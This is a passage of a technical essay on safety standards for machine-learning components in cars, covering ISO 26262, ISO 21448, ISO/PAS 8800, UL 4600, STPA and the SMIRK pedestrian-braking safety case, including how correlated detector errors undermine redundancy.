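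Gottschalk and colleagues also grouped the images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was lowest, between 0.23 and 0.45, for the images with the greatest uncertainty, and close to 1 for those on which the networks were most confident. Wrong or ambiguous labels in the test set might explain some of this, because two good networks would both appear to fail on a wrong label. But if the pattern also holds for real misses, the second detector helps least when the first is confidently wrong, and a monitor that relies on low confidence would not detect those misses either.

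For two detectors that each miss a proportion p of pedestrians, with correlation ρ between their misses, Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximation for the probability that both miss the same one:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the result is about one in 10,000, as in the example above. If correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 also applied to pedestrian detectors, the second detector would find only about 26% to 43% of the people the first one missed. This is far from certain, because the classifiers in the experiment were small and wrong on 9% to 34% of images, and errors as rare as one in 1,000 may be correlated differently.

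Gottschalk and colleagues tried to remove the correlation between the networks' errors, with limited success. Adding a training term that penalised shared errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. The researchers also imitated different sensors by showing the networks up to five views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions. This worked better, but the errors were still far from independent.

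Proving that the correlation is low takes almost as much data as testing the combined system. Suppose both detectors may miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and the team wants 95% confidence. Testing the pair directly takes about three million encounters without a joint miss. If the team can assume independence, it only has to show that each detector misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per detector without a miss. But showing that the correlation is low enough to justify this smaller test takes about 2.7 million encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. The hundredfold saving in the earlier BMW example with three sensors also relied on independence.

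Physically different sensors should do better than two networks that process similar images. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence is a reasonable assumption when sunlight blinds a camera, because a radar can still measure distance. The assumption can fail for faults that arise before the system combines the sensor data. A frozen or delayed frame disrupts the timing of the combination. A calibration error shifts the reported position of everything a sensor detects, although each sensor appears healthy on its own. These count as faults under ISO 26262, so checking the independence of two sensors takes work under both standards.

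Redundancy is still useful without independence, as Hatton found for conventional software. In the low-sun example, the joint miss rate of one in 10,000 is a tenth of a single detector's. A company can claim this improvement if it has measured the joint rate, but it cannot calculate that rate by multiplying the two individual rates.

The improvement also leads to more unnecessary braking. If either detector can trigger braking and each causes one false alarm in 10,000 hours, the car brakes for no reason about once in 5,000 hours, unless the false alarms coincide. Requiring both detectors to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the car then misses a pedestrian whenever either detector does, which happens in almost two of every 1,000 encounters.

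The benefit also lasts only while both channels work. If a fault silently disables one, the joint miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The driver would notice nothing on an ordinary trip, because the other detector still finds nearly every pedestrian. This is a latent fault in the sense of Part 5, and its danger depends on the pedestrians that the remaining detector misses.

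## How ISO/PAS 8800 and the next editions adapt both standards

The ISO subcommittee for road-vehicle electronics produced both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It responded to machine learning with a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. BSI issues the same text in Britain as PD ISO/PAS 8800. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) explains that ISO uses the publicly available specification (PAS) format for fast-moving fields because a PAS takes less time to produce than a full standard.

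The PAS covers safety-related systems in series-production vehicles that use AI, including some that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. The PAS applies to this unit, but ISO 21448 does not, because it covers functions that need to understand the vehicle's surroundings. For an AEB system with a pedestrian detector, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the PAS all apply.

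### One causal model for two kinds of error

The PAS keeps the division of labour between the two standards. Engineers tailor or extend the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system, and extend the concepts of ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. ISO's August 2024 draft listed Part 4 (the system), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262 for tailoring, but the final text refers to the whole series.

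Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model of an AI system's insufficiencies. The model sets out a chain of cause and effect, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Like Burton's model, it separates an error from its origin. Because ISO/PAS 8800 covers both faults and insufficiencies, a team can start from an error, such as a missing bounding box, and classify the cause later.

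According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, the team next estimates how much the error matters for safety, looks for the root cause, and chooses a remedy to match. The root cause may lie in the safety requirements, the data or the model design. In the earlier example of labellers who skipped half-hidden pedestrians, the root cause is in the data, so the team corrects the labels and the labelling process.

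The old boundary remains, though. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example that reproduces many of the requirements, including that companies "shall" fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" pose no unreasonable risk. The corresponding statement in ISO 21448 is an assumption in the Introduction. Because ISO/PAS 8800 makes it a requirement, a company that claims conformity has to show that it has done the ISO 26262 work.

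The word "classic" in this requirement suggests that some systematic faults are not classic and that ISO 26262 alone does not deal with them. A bug in the inference code is surely classic. Wrong labels presumably are not, but Hawkins does not define the term, and a bug in a labelling program could count as either. The distinction matters less than before, because the PAS has its own clauses on data and tools.

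### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on the network

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers analyze hazards for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system, which contains the trained model and its pre- and post-processing. If they allocate none, there is nothing to apply the PAS to. A QM rating can therefore exclude a detector from the PAS process unless engineers include it through the SOTIF analysis, as Qualcomm's engineers recommended for their hands-off driving example.

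Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, follows the process for a network that finds road signs in camera images. This is BSI's traffic-sign example from the discussion of faults and insufficiencies. The vehicle-level analysis gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this number, the frame rate and the braking distance, the system engineers derive three requirements:

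- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The example does not state how many misses are allowed or how the 95% was calculated. That calculation is difficult because a per-frame rate does not determine how many signs the car misses. As with the two obstacle detectors compared earlier, random misses in 5% of frames do little harm, but a network that misses one sign in twenty in every frame also meets the 95% requirement.

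The limit on false detections has the same weakness. At 30 frames a second, 1% amounts to 1,080 false stop signs an hour. Software that tracks objects across frames can discard most of them if they appear at random, but not an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes a related criticism. It observes that the PAS assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates that engineers can verify, and has assigned those rates to the AI component. The paper argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not yet provide such a breakdown for level 3 systems, so the PAS starts from an input that nobody has produced. This criticism may be biased, because the paper offers its own framework as the remedy, but the missing step in Hawkins's example supports it.

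### Refining the requirements

Next, the team defines the input space, the range of inputs the network has to handle. It has two layers. One describes the roads, weather, light and objects in the world, and the other describes the data, such as image size and resolution. The team then refines the allocated requirements until they can be used to build and test a network. Each refined requirement has to trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency.

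Hawkins combines the three stop-sign requirements into one figure, the mean average precision. This score, between 0 and 1, reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its bounding boxes fit. It must stay at or above 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

A single score is convenient for comparing networks but can hide a violation of one of the three requirements. Hawkins acknowledges that the team has to justify the threshold against each of them. This can be hard for the position requirement, because a threshold that is reasonable for finding signs may be useless for locating them. The score measures fit as the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, an error of 1.2 metres at 80 metres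 changes the width of the box by only 1.5%, and the overlap is still about 97%. At an overlap of 50%, the estimate could be 57 or 113 metres.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements differently for the module that decides whether a car is on a motorway. They start from a SOTIF requirement for diverse sensing, then go through a list of desirable properties. For robustness, the module must lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by up to five metres. For fairness, its accuracy may vary by no more than two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural roads, or between dry and wet ones. From the safety analysis, they add that if the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds.

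The fairness rule would suit a pedestrian detector well. A team could require the detection rate for wheelchair users to be within two percentage points of the rate for everyone else, which would expose a network that does well on average but badly for wheelchair users. A test with 100 wheelchair users would be too small to prove that a detector meets this requirement, because if it found 97 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 92% and 99%.

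The confidence rule is weaker. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 if validation shows too much risk. That helps only with errors the module makes with low confidence, and a network can also be wrong with high confidence.

### Data, training and tests

Clause 11 defines a separate life cycle for data, covering requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with safety analysis throughout. It comes closer than any other part of the PAS to providing what Salay and Czarnecki found missing from the draft SOTIF specification, a process for developing a trained component. According to Hawkins, the team has to identify weaknesses in the data that could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link every data requirement to a safety requirement.

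In the road-sign example, the data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. One labelling rule is that a box must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it. Labellers are trained in this rule, and someone checks random samples of their work. If a similar rule existed for pedestrians, labellers who skipped people behind parked cars would be violating a written requirement, and an auditor could find the violation.

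The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, but the car is for the United Kingdom, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It finds too few wildlife warning signs and merges them into one class, which restores the balance but means the network no longer distinguishes between the animals. There are also too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. It uses simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and spot-checks the results for realism.

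Completeness is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The team wants images for each viable combination of conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations if all are viable. Spread evenly, 52,000 images would provide about 30 per combination, but less than one per combination for each of the 43 classes of sign. In practice, images cluster in good weather, so many combinations would be empty. Cheng and colleagues designed their method, which covers only pairs of conditions, for this problem.

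For training, Hawkins starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck and trains many candidates. The team tests them on internal data, keeps those that meet the requirements, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, logging the reasons for each choice. This makes use of the variation between training runs, which is otherwise a nuisance. But choosing the best of many candidates on one set of images also favours networks that happened to do well on that set, so the final test needs different data. In the example, people who took no part in development compile the verification data and include more extreme cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

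The tests use methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262. Engineers derive test cases from requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and experience, and each case needs pass/fail criteria. A criterion for a set of images can be a rate. This avoids a problem with Part 6, under which every known failure counts as serious even though every detector misses some people.

The selected network kept its score of 0.90 only up to level 0.5 on the artificial haze scale, although the required range included high fog. A conventional unit that failed such a test would go back to its programmers, and the sign detector may go back for more training too. But the PAS also requires the team to tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle about any part of the input space where the network falls short. Those engineers can then add a sensor or, as Hawkins suggests, allow the system to operate only up to a certain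 level of fog.

### Safety analysis, the argument and the years in service

Safety analysis under Clause 13 looks for errors that could violate the safety requirements and for their causes. The techniques Abbaspour and colleagues list are mostly familiar: fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and STPA, the control-loop method that researchers have extended to end-to-end driving models. ISO says its approach focuses on insufficiencies.

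The team uses the results in an assurance argument, which it starts at the beginning of the project and extends at each step. Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers this argument, and an annex gives an example structure. In Hawkins's case, separate parts of the argument address whether the network's requirements are adequate, whether the data are adequate, and whether the tests show that the requirements are met. The team has to rely more on the argument than it would under ISO 26262, where the ASIL determines which methods to use.

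Under Clause 14, which covers operation, companies collect field data, evaluate new risks and periodically re-examine the argument. If they modify the AI system, they have to approve it again before release. This partly solves the retraining problem, because new weights cannot be released under the old approval, but it does not limit what the company has to retest. Clause 15 covers the frameworks and tools used for training, which Part 8 of ISO 26262 addresses only in general terms.

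A battery case study in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* shows that assuring an AI function is easier when part of the work can stay under ISO 26262. A conventional monitor runs beside a trained model that estimates the battery's charge, and uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to a runaway reaction. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level, which reduces the requirements on the model. But the paper warns that the monitor must catch every way the model can fail. This one can miss an estimate stuck at a plausible value, for instance, so some responsibility for safety stays with the model. A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor this way because it has no simple measurement comparable to battery temperature.

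### The annexes on ISO 26262 and software units

Two annexes bear on how much of Part 6 applies to a neural network. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and Annex F covers identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. The free previews of the PAS show only the headings of these annexes. Both annexes are informative, so they contain no requirements.

In the August 2024 draft, the headings of Annex C include one subclause on tailoring Part 4 and another on tailoring Part 6, but none on hardware. This is consistent with the committee leaving the ordinary rules for chips in force, although the fault-injection studies found that the danger of a flipped bit depends on the network and the scene. The whole annex is seven pages long in the final edition. Salay and Czarnecki needed a full report to go through the software requirements alone, so the annex can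 hardly treat each method in the same detail.

The three-page Annex F answers the question of what counts as a software unit in a neural network, on which much of Part 6 depends. Engineers have to verify every software unit against its own requirements. If the entire network is one unit, its requirements are those of the detector, and unit testing means measuring how many pedestrians it misses. If each layer is a unit, engineers need requirements for each layer, which nobody knows how to write. If the unit is the code that runs the calculation, Part 6 applies easily but doesn't cover the weights. ISO evidently found that the existing standard did not settle the question.

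### The pedestrian detector

Applied to the AEB system with its camera, the process assigns evidence to most of the gaps found so far:

| Gap | Evidence under the PAS | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully define a pedestrian | A defined input space; limits on misses for each listed group and on how long the detector may lose someone | Groups that nobody listed |
| Labellers skipped half-hidden people | A labelling rule traced to a safety requirement; training and random checks | How many wrong labels the checks overlook |
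| The data contain no wheelchair users | Safety analysis of the data; a completeness requirement | How many images are enough |
| The detector misses people in low sun | Tests at several strengths of glare; known limits reported to the vehicle's engineers | How closely synthetic glare resembles real glare |
| Code coverage is uninformative about weights | Independent test images chosen by condition | When the tests are sufficient |
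| Rounding changes the weights in the car | An evaluation of the differences between the development and target environments | Rare inputs on which the two versions differ |
| Retraining changes all the weights | New validation and approval before release | How to limit the retest |
| A flipped bit hides a pedestrian | The hardware analysis in ISO 26262 | Who supplies the confidence scores it needs |

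With low sun, the sequence might go like this. The vehicle-level analysis identifies failure to brake for a pedestrian as a hazard. The engineers require the detector not to lose a pedestrian in the car's path for more than 0.3 seconds. The AI team includes glare in the input space and specifies 5,000 images with the sun at different heights. Tests show that the detector meets the requirement except when the sun is within ten degrees of the pedestrian. More images help a little, but not enough. The team reports this region as a known insufficiency, and the vehicle's engineers add a radar. They then have to show that the radar detects the pedestrians the camera misses, and the functional safety engineers have to analyse the radar's own faults.

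A good SOTIF team could already carry out every step in this sequence under the 2022 standard, but the sequence gives each step an owner, a document and a link to the next. With a data requirement and an audit in place, both safety teams can see that whoever manages the data is responsible for dealing with bad labels, so neither team can leave them to the other.

### How good is good enough

The PAS concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. It does not specify how many misses are acceptable or how many images the company should collect. ISO states in the Introduction that uses of AI vary so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would ensure an acceptably low remaining risk.

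In place of the Part 6 methods that do not work for weights, ISO/PAS 8800 lets each manufacturer choose its own criteria and argue that they are sufficient. Under ISO 26262, a rating of ASIL D comes with a list of highly recommended methods, and an assessor can check whether the company used them. The list may not guarantee safety, but it sets a minimum that does not depend on the company. Under the PAS, one manufacturer could require a score of 0.90 and another 0.95, and each could write a coherent argument for its choice. The assessor then has to judge the reasoning behind the number, and two competent assessors may disagree.

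A fixed list might well have been worse. If ISO had prescribed a metric early, it could have chosen one like neuron coverage, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to hidden errors. Requirements that suited both an engine controller and a pedestrian detector would also have been too vague to help with either. Without a fixed list, though, for learned components ISO 21448's assumption about systematic faults now depends on the quality of each company's argument instead of a common standard of rigour.

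The process also fits some kinds of AI better than others. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument around the hazardous event of delayed steering. It finds the solutions in both the PAS and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. The difficulties include latency and value alignment (ensuring that the model pursues what people intend), which the PAS covers in only a few short sections. The paper also distinguishes assurance by the model's provider from assurance by the vehicle's safety engineers. The dataset life cycle depends on a company being able to inspect and change its training data. A carmaker that buys a pretrained model often cannot do this and can test only the model it receives.

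Evidence from companies is limited. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers, then held six interviews to evaluate their proposals. Some individuals knew the PAS, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. Problems arose throughout development, and one theme was that a mismatch between the standards and real work makes verification more burdensome and leads to shortcuts. Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and the PAS was less than two years old. They do suggest that we cannot assume companies already develop their detectors this way just because the PAS exists.

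### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI in any industry. The adapted parts include those on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, and redundant architectures. The report classifies AI by technology class and usage level. The technology class depends on how complex the problem is and how well existing safety standards transfer to the technology. The usage level depends on the task the AI performs.

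In ISO's account, Class I corresponds to AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. The toy detector with two neurons might qualify if it had a complete written specification, since engineers can check its weights against the required rule. A real pedestrian detector does not qualify, for the reasons given in the comparison with Part 6. The usage levels distinguish, among other things, between AI that performs the function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. The PAS covers both, so it would apply to a pedestrian detector and to a monitor trained to predict the detector's mistakes.

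ISO chose not to use these classes and levels explicitly in the PAS. The document applies if engineers have allocated safety requirements to the AI. This simpler test avoids arguments over classification. But if a class were assigned at the start of a project, a team could learn, before anyone has invested in its technology, that existing standards are known to be inadequate for it.

ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and its Annex B, which Simkin lists as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems", applies the PAS to them. The PAS cites ISO/TS 5083 as a draft because ISO had not yet published it when the PAS came out. The PAS also lists it as one of the documents a company can use for the hazard analysis that the PAS leaves out. For a robotaxi, this could supply part of the missing breakdown from vehicle risk to component requirements. AEB is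 a driver assistance function, so an AEB team has to rely on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for that step.

### The revisions under way

All three documents are now due for new editions, but the work is at an early stage. The catalogues of standards bodies give the following status:

| Document | Latest recorded stage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, Part 1 (vocabulary) | Working draft, comment period closed | 3 March 2026 |
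| ISO 26262, Part 2 (management) | Project under way; no stage given | Began 21 October 2024 |
| ISO 26262, Part 9 (ASIL-oriented analyses) | Working draft, comment period closed | 3 March 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Working draft, study initiated | 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, to be revised | No date given for this stage |

A working draft circulates among experts before the wider committee votes on it, and a draft international standard (DIS) comes later. The *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, lists ISO/DIS 26262-2 as the planned document number for Part 2. This shows that the committee intends to produce a DIS, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Given the recorded stages of Parts 1 and 9, a new edition of the whole series is unlikely to be imminent.

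None of the scopes for these drafts includes a change on AI. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* still excludes the nominal performance of E/E systems, the exclusion that made a SOTIF standard necessary. The scope of the ISO 21448 draft still excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series" and does not mention AI. However, catalogue entries may repeat the previous edition's text, so they are weak evidence of what the new clauses will contain.

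The vocabulary in Part 1 of ISO 26262 may matter most, because its new definitions apply in ISO 21448 wherever that standard has none of its own. If the committee redefined "systematic fault" to include or exclude defects in training data, the boundary between the two standards would move without any change to the text of ISO 21448.

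## Safety cases that do not divide hazards by cause

The drafts for the next editions appear to keep the distinction between faults and insufficiencies. A company can avoid relying on that distinction by basing its safety argument on the harm the car might do to people. For the AEB system, the argument might start with the claim that the vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian at most once in a million hours. Failures caused by a locked-up chip, low sun or wrong training labels all count against that limit. Engineers still have to look for each of these causes, but the argument has no gap if they disagree about which standard covers the labels.

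This is a safety case with a wider scope than the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, which is also a safety case. The safety case that ISO 26262 requires has to show only that functional safety has been achieved. The automotive software consortium MISRA limited its 2019 guidelines on safety arguments to that kind of safety case. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by the same MISRA working group, models personal transport as a service, with examples from development, manufacturing, operation and decommissioning.

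### Koopman and Widen's redefinition of safety

Koopman and Widen argue that the definitions in both standards are too narrow for driverless cars. Under ISO 26262, companies tend to assess hazards one by one and call the system safe if none poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. If a company accepts 50 unrelated hazards, each of which injures someone once every 100 million hours, together they injure someone once every two million hours.

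Koopman and Widen also object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. That may be impossible if most of the risk comes from a very large number of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs once in a billion hours. Together they occur once in 100,000 hours. Testing for 30 million hours would expose only about 300 kinds, and fixing all of those would lower the rate by 3%.

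Some of their examples involve neither a malfunction nor a crash. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which avoided a crash but could block a fire engine. Tesla had programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, so the cars were working as designed when the company had to recall them.

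Koopman and Widen therefore propose new definitions, here in abridged form:

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including damage to property and harm to society, whoever is to blame.
- Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders.
- A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system.
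- A system is acceptable if it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case.

A constraint can limit the total risk or how that risk is distributed among people. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If there were 100 deaths before, including 20 pedestrians, there would now be 50, including 40 pedestrians. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this out even though a limit on total deaths would allow it.

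Koopman and Widen aim to broaden what counts as safety, not to settle the border between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. But their definitions mention neither malfunctions nor insufficiencies, so a car can violate a constraint whatever the cause. They rejected the option of reading the existing terms more broadly, because companies that want cheap compliance will choose the narrowest reading. Their own terms also leave much to judgement, such as who counts as a stakeholder and what to do when constraints conflict. They call the proposal the start of a discussion.

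### UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, centres on the safety case. Its third edition came out in 2023. According to Koopman and Widen, acceptability under UL 4600 depends on the overall risk of the system, and the standard highly recommends adding up the individual risks. Koopman was one of its main authors, so his favourable view of it is not independent. The standard also contains long lists of "prompt elements", which are unusual conditions and other matters for the team to consider.

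Its terms are meant to be compatible with those of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a company can use work done under both standards as evidence. Suppose the limit for failing to brake is once in a million hours, or 1,000 FIT. Hardware failures might account for 50 FIT, based on the ISO 26262 analysis, and the detector's misses for 700, based on SOTIF tests. That leaves 250 FIT for software bugs, combinations of causes and anything the team has overlooked. ISO 26262 gives no rate for bugs, so the company has to explain why 250 is enough. The company needs evidence from both standards to support the claim that the system meets the limit, and a reviewer can see how much of that claim rests on judgement.

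UL 4600 also treats the risk estimate at release as uncertain. It requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road. If cars fail to detect pedestrians more often than the safety case allows, the claim is false even if nobody yet knows why. Crashes are too rare to serve as the only indicator, so companies also need indicators that give early warning. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of two such indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

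UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, but lets the safety case define what is acceptable. A company could therefore write a consistent argument for a weak target, as it could under ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 is also intended for autonomous vehicles, so an AEB team would be borrowing its method, not applying the standard as intended.

### One braking command analysed with STPA

A safety case of this kind needs a hazard analysis that does not start from faults. One option is STPA, a control-loop method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT and researchers have extended to end-to-end driving models. Engineers first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then list the ways each command could be unsafe and look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

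The AEB software has to send its braking request early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. A car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, so braking has to begin at least one second before the car would reach the pedestrian at constant speed. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the software has to send the request at least 1.2 seconds before.

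| How the request can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | No request although a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking |
| Given when it should not be | Full braking on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Given at the wrong time | A request 0.6 seconds before the collision |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The request ends while the car is moving and the pedestrian is still in its path |

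Suppose the car starts to brake 16 metres from the pedestrian and releases the brakes after one second. It has slowed to 8 m/s and is four metres away, so it hits the pedestrian half a second later. This could happen in several ways:

- Glare hides the pedestrian, and the detector's box disappears.
- A flipped bit in a weight lowers the confidence score below the threshold.
- A bug makes the software treat a delayed camera frame as an empty road.
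- The specification limits AEB braking to one second, to reduce the harm from false detections.
- The startled driver touches the accelerator, and the system takes this as a wish to override it.

One requirement addresses the first three causes, which are an insufficiency, a random hardware fault and a systematic fault. The software must keep braking until the car has stopped or there is positive evidence that the path is clear, and a missing box does not count as such evidence. The fourth cause is the specification, which conflicts with the new requirement and has to change. For the fifth, the team has to decide when a driver may override the system.

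The requirement also makes the effects of false detections worse, because the car brakes longer for an advertising board that looks like a person. STPA shows this conflict because it lists unwanted braking in the same table, but it doesn't give the probabilities needed to choose between the two risks. The team has to get those from tests, and it still has to find the cause of a failure before repairing it.

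### SMIRK, a safety case for a pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe to be the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar software calculates that the car will reach an object in under four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" determines whether to accept the detection. The cage contains a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then leaves braking to the driver.

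The team chose very easy conditions: rural roads with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, a top speed of 70 km/h, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, which excludes low sun.

Borg and colleagues followed the SOTIF process for the system as a whole. After specifying the function, they identified two hazards in a workshop. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. In the second, SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team then repeatedly tested and modified the system. For example, the cage could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within ten metres.

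The safety case for the learned component uses AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Its lead author, Hawkins, also wrote the road-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and together the stages require 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

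The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others, a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, for the final verification. Engineers who had not developed the model ran those tests on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
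|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentage in the first row is out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score about 96%. The position requirement allowed an error of up to 50 centimetres, and the largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

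SMIRK does not meet all its written requirements, with or without the cage, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every one. The written requirements allow at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the test tables use a limit of 3%. SMIRK exceeds the 1% limit with the cage, and exceeds the limit on false detections without it.

The cage removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all of them within 50 metres. About 92% of the added misses were of the construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the businesswoman's hardly changed. The training data contained no construction workers, so the cage may have rejected him because of his unfamiliar clothes. Koopman and Widen use a very similar example, in which a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing fails to recognise a construction worker as a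 person. In SMIRK, however, the detector recognised the construction worker almost every time, and the safety mechanism caused the added misses by rejecting correct detections. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how hard this trade-off can be. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested four image classifiers with three methods for rejecting unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of other everyday subjects, rejecting 95% of them meant also rejecting 46% to 72% of the familiar ones.

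SMIRK also drove through 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as distance and walking speed. It requested braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. The car and the pedestrian took about a second to meet, long enough for full braking to reduce the speed by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" but do not explain why. It could be a bug, a slow brake model or a design limit, and a vehicle-level safety case would need an explanation whatever the cause.

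### If the assumption about functional safety fails

The safety case covers only SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component. Borg and colleagues explicitly assume (A1.1) that the component's safety requirements are correct, because functional safety and SOTIF work had already been done. The argument also depends on the rest of the system working. If either premise fails, how much of the argument still holds depends on what went wrong.

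If the hazard analysis is incomplete, the car can be dangerous even when all 34 items of evidence are in order. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so its safety case does not address someone who has fallen in the road. The percentages are also open to question. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked it in its own tests but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

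A software bug outside the network could leave the detector's test scores unchanged. For example, if the radar software calculated twice the true time to collision, SMIRK would check the camera image two seconds before a collision instead of four. The system tests might not reveal this bug either, because they measure the delay from the moment the radar software reports less than four seconds, and that delay would still be zero. The car would stop closer to the pedestrian, but many tests would still end without a collision. At 19 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time if it starts braking 1.2 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian.

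The safety case contains no evidence about random hardware faults in an ageing car. This is reasonable for a simulator demonstration, and the team says that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

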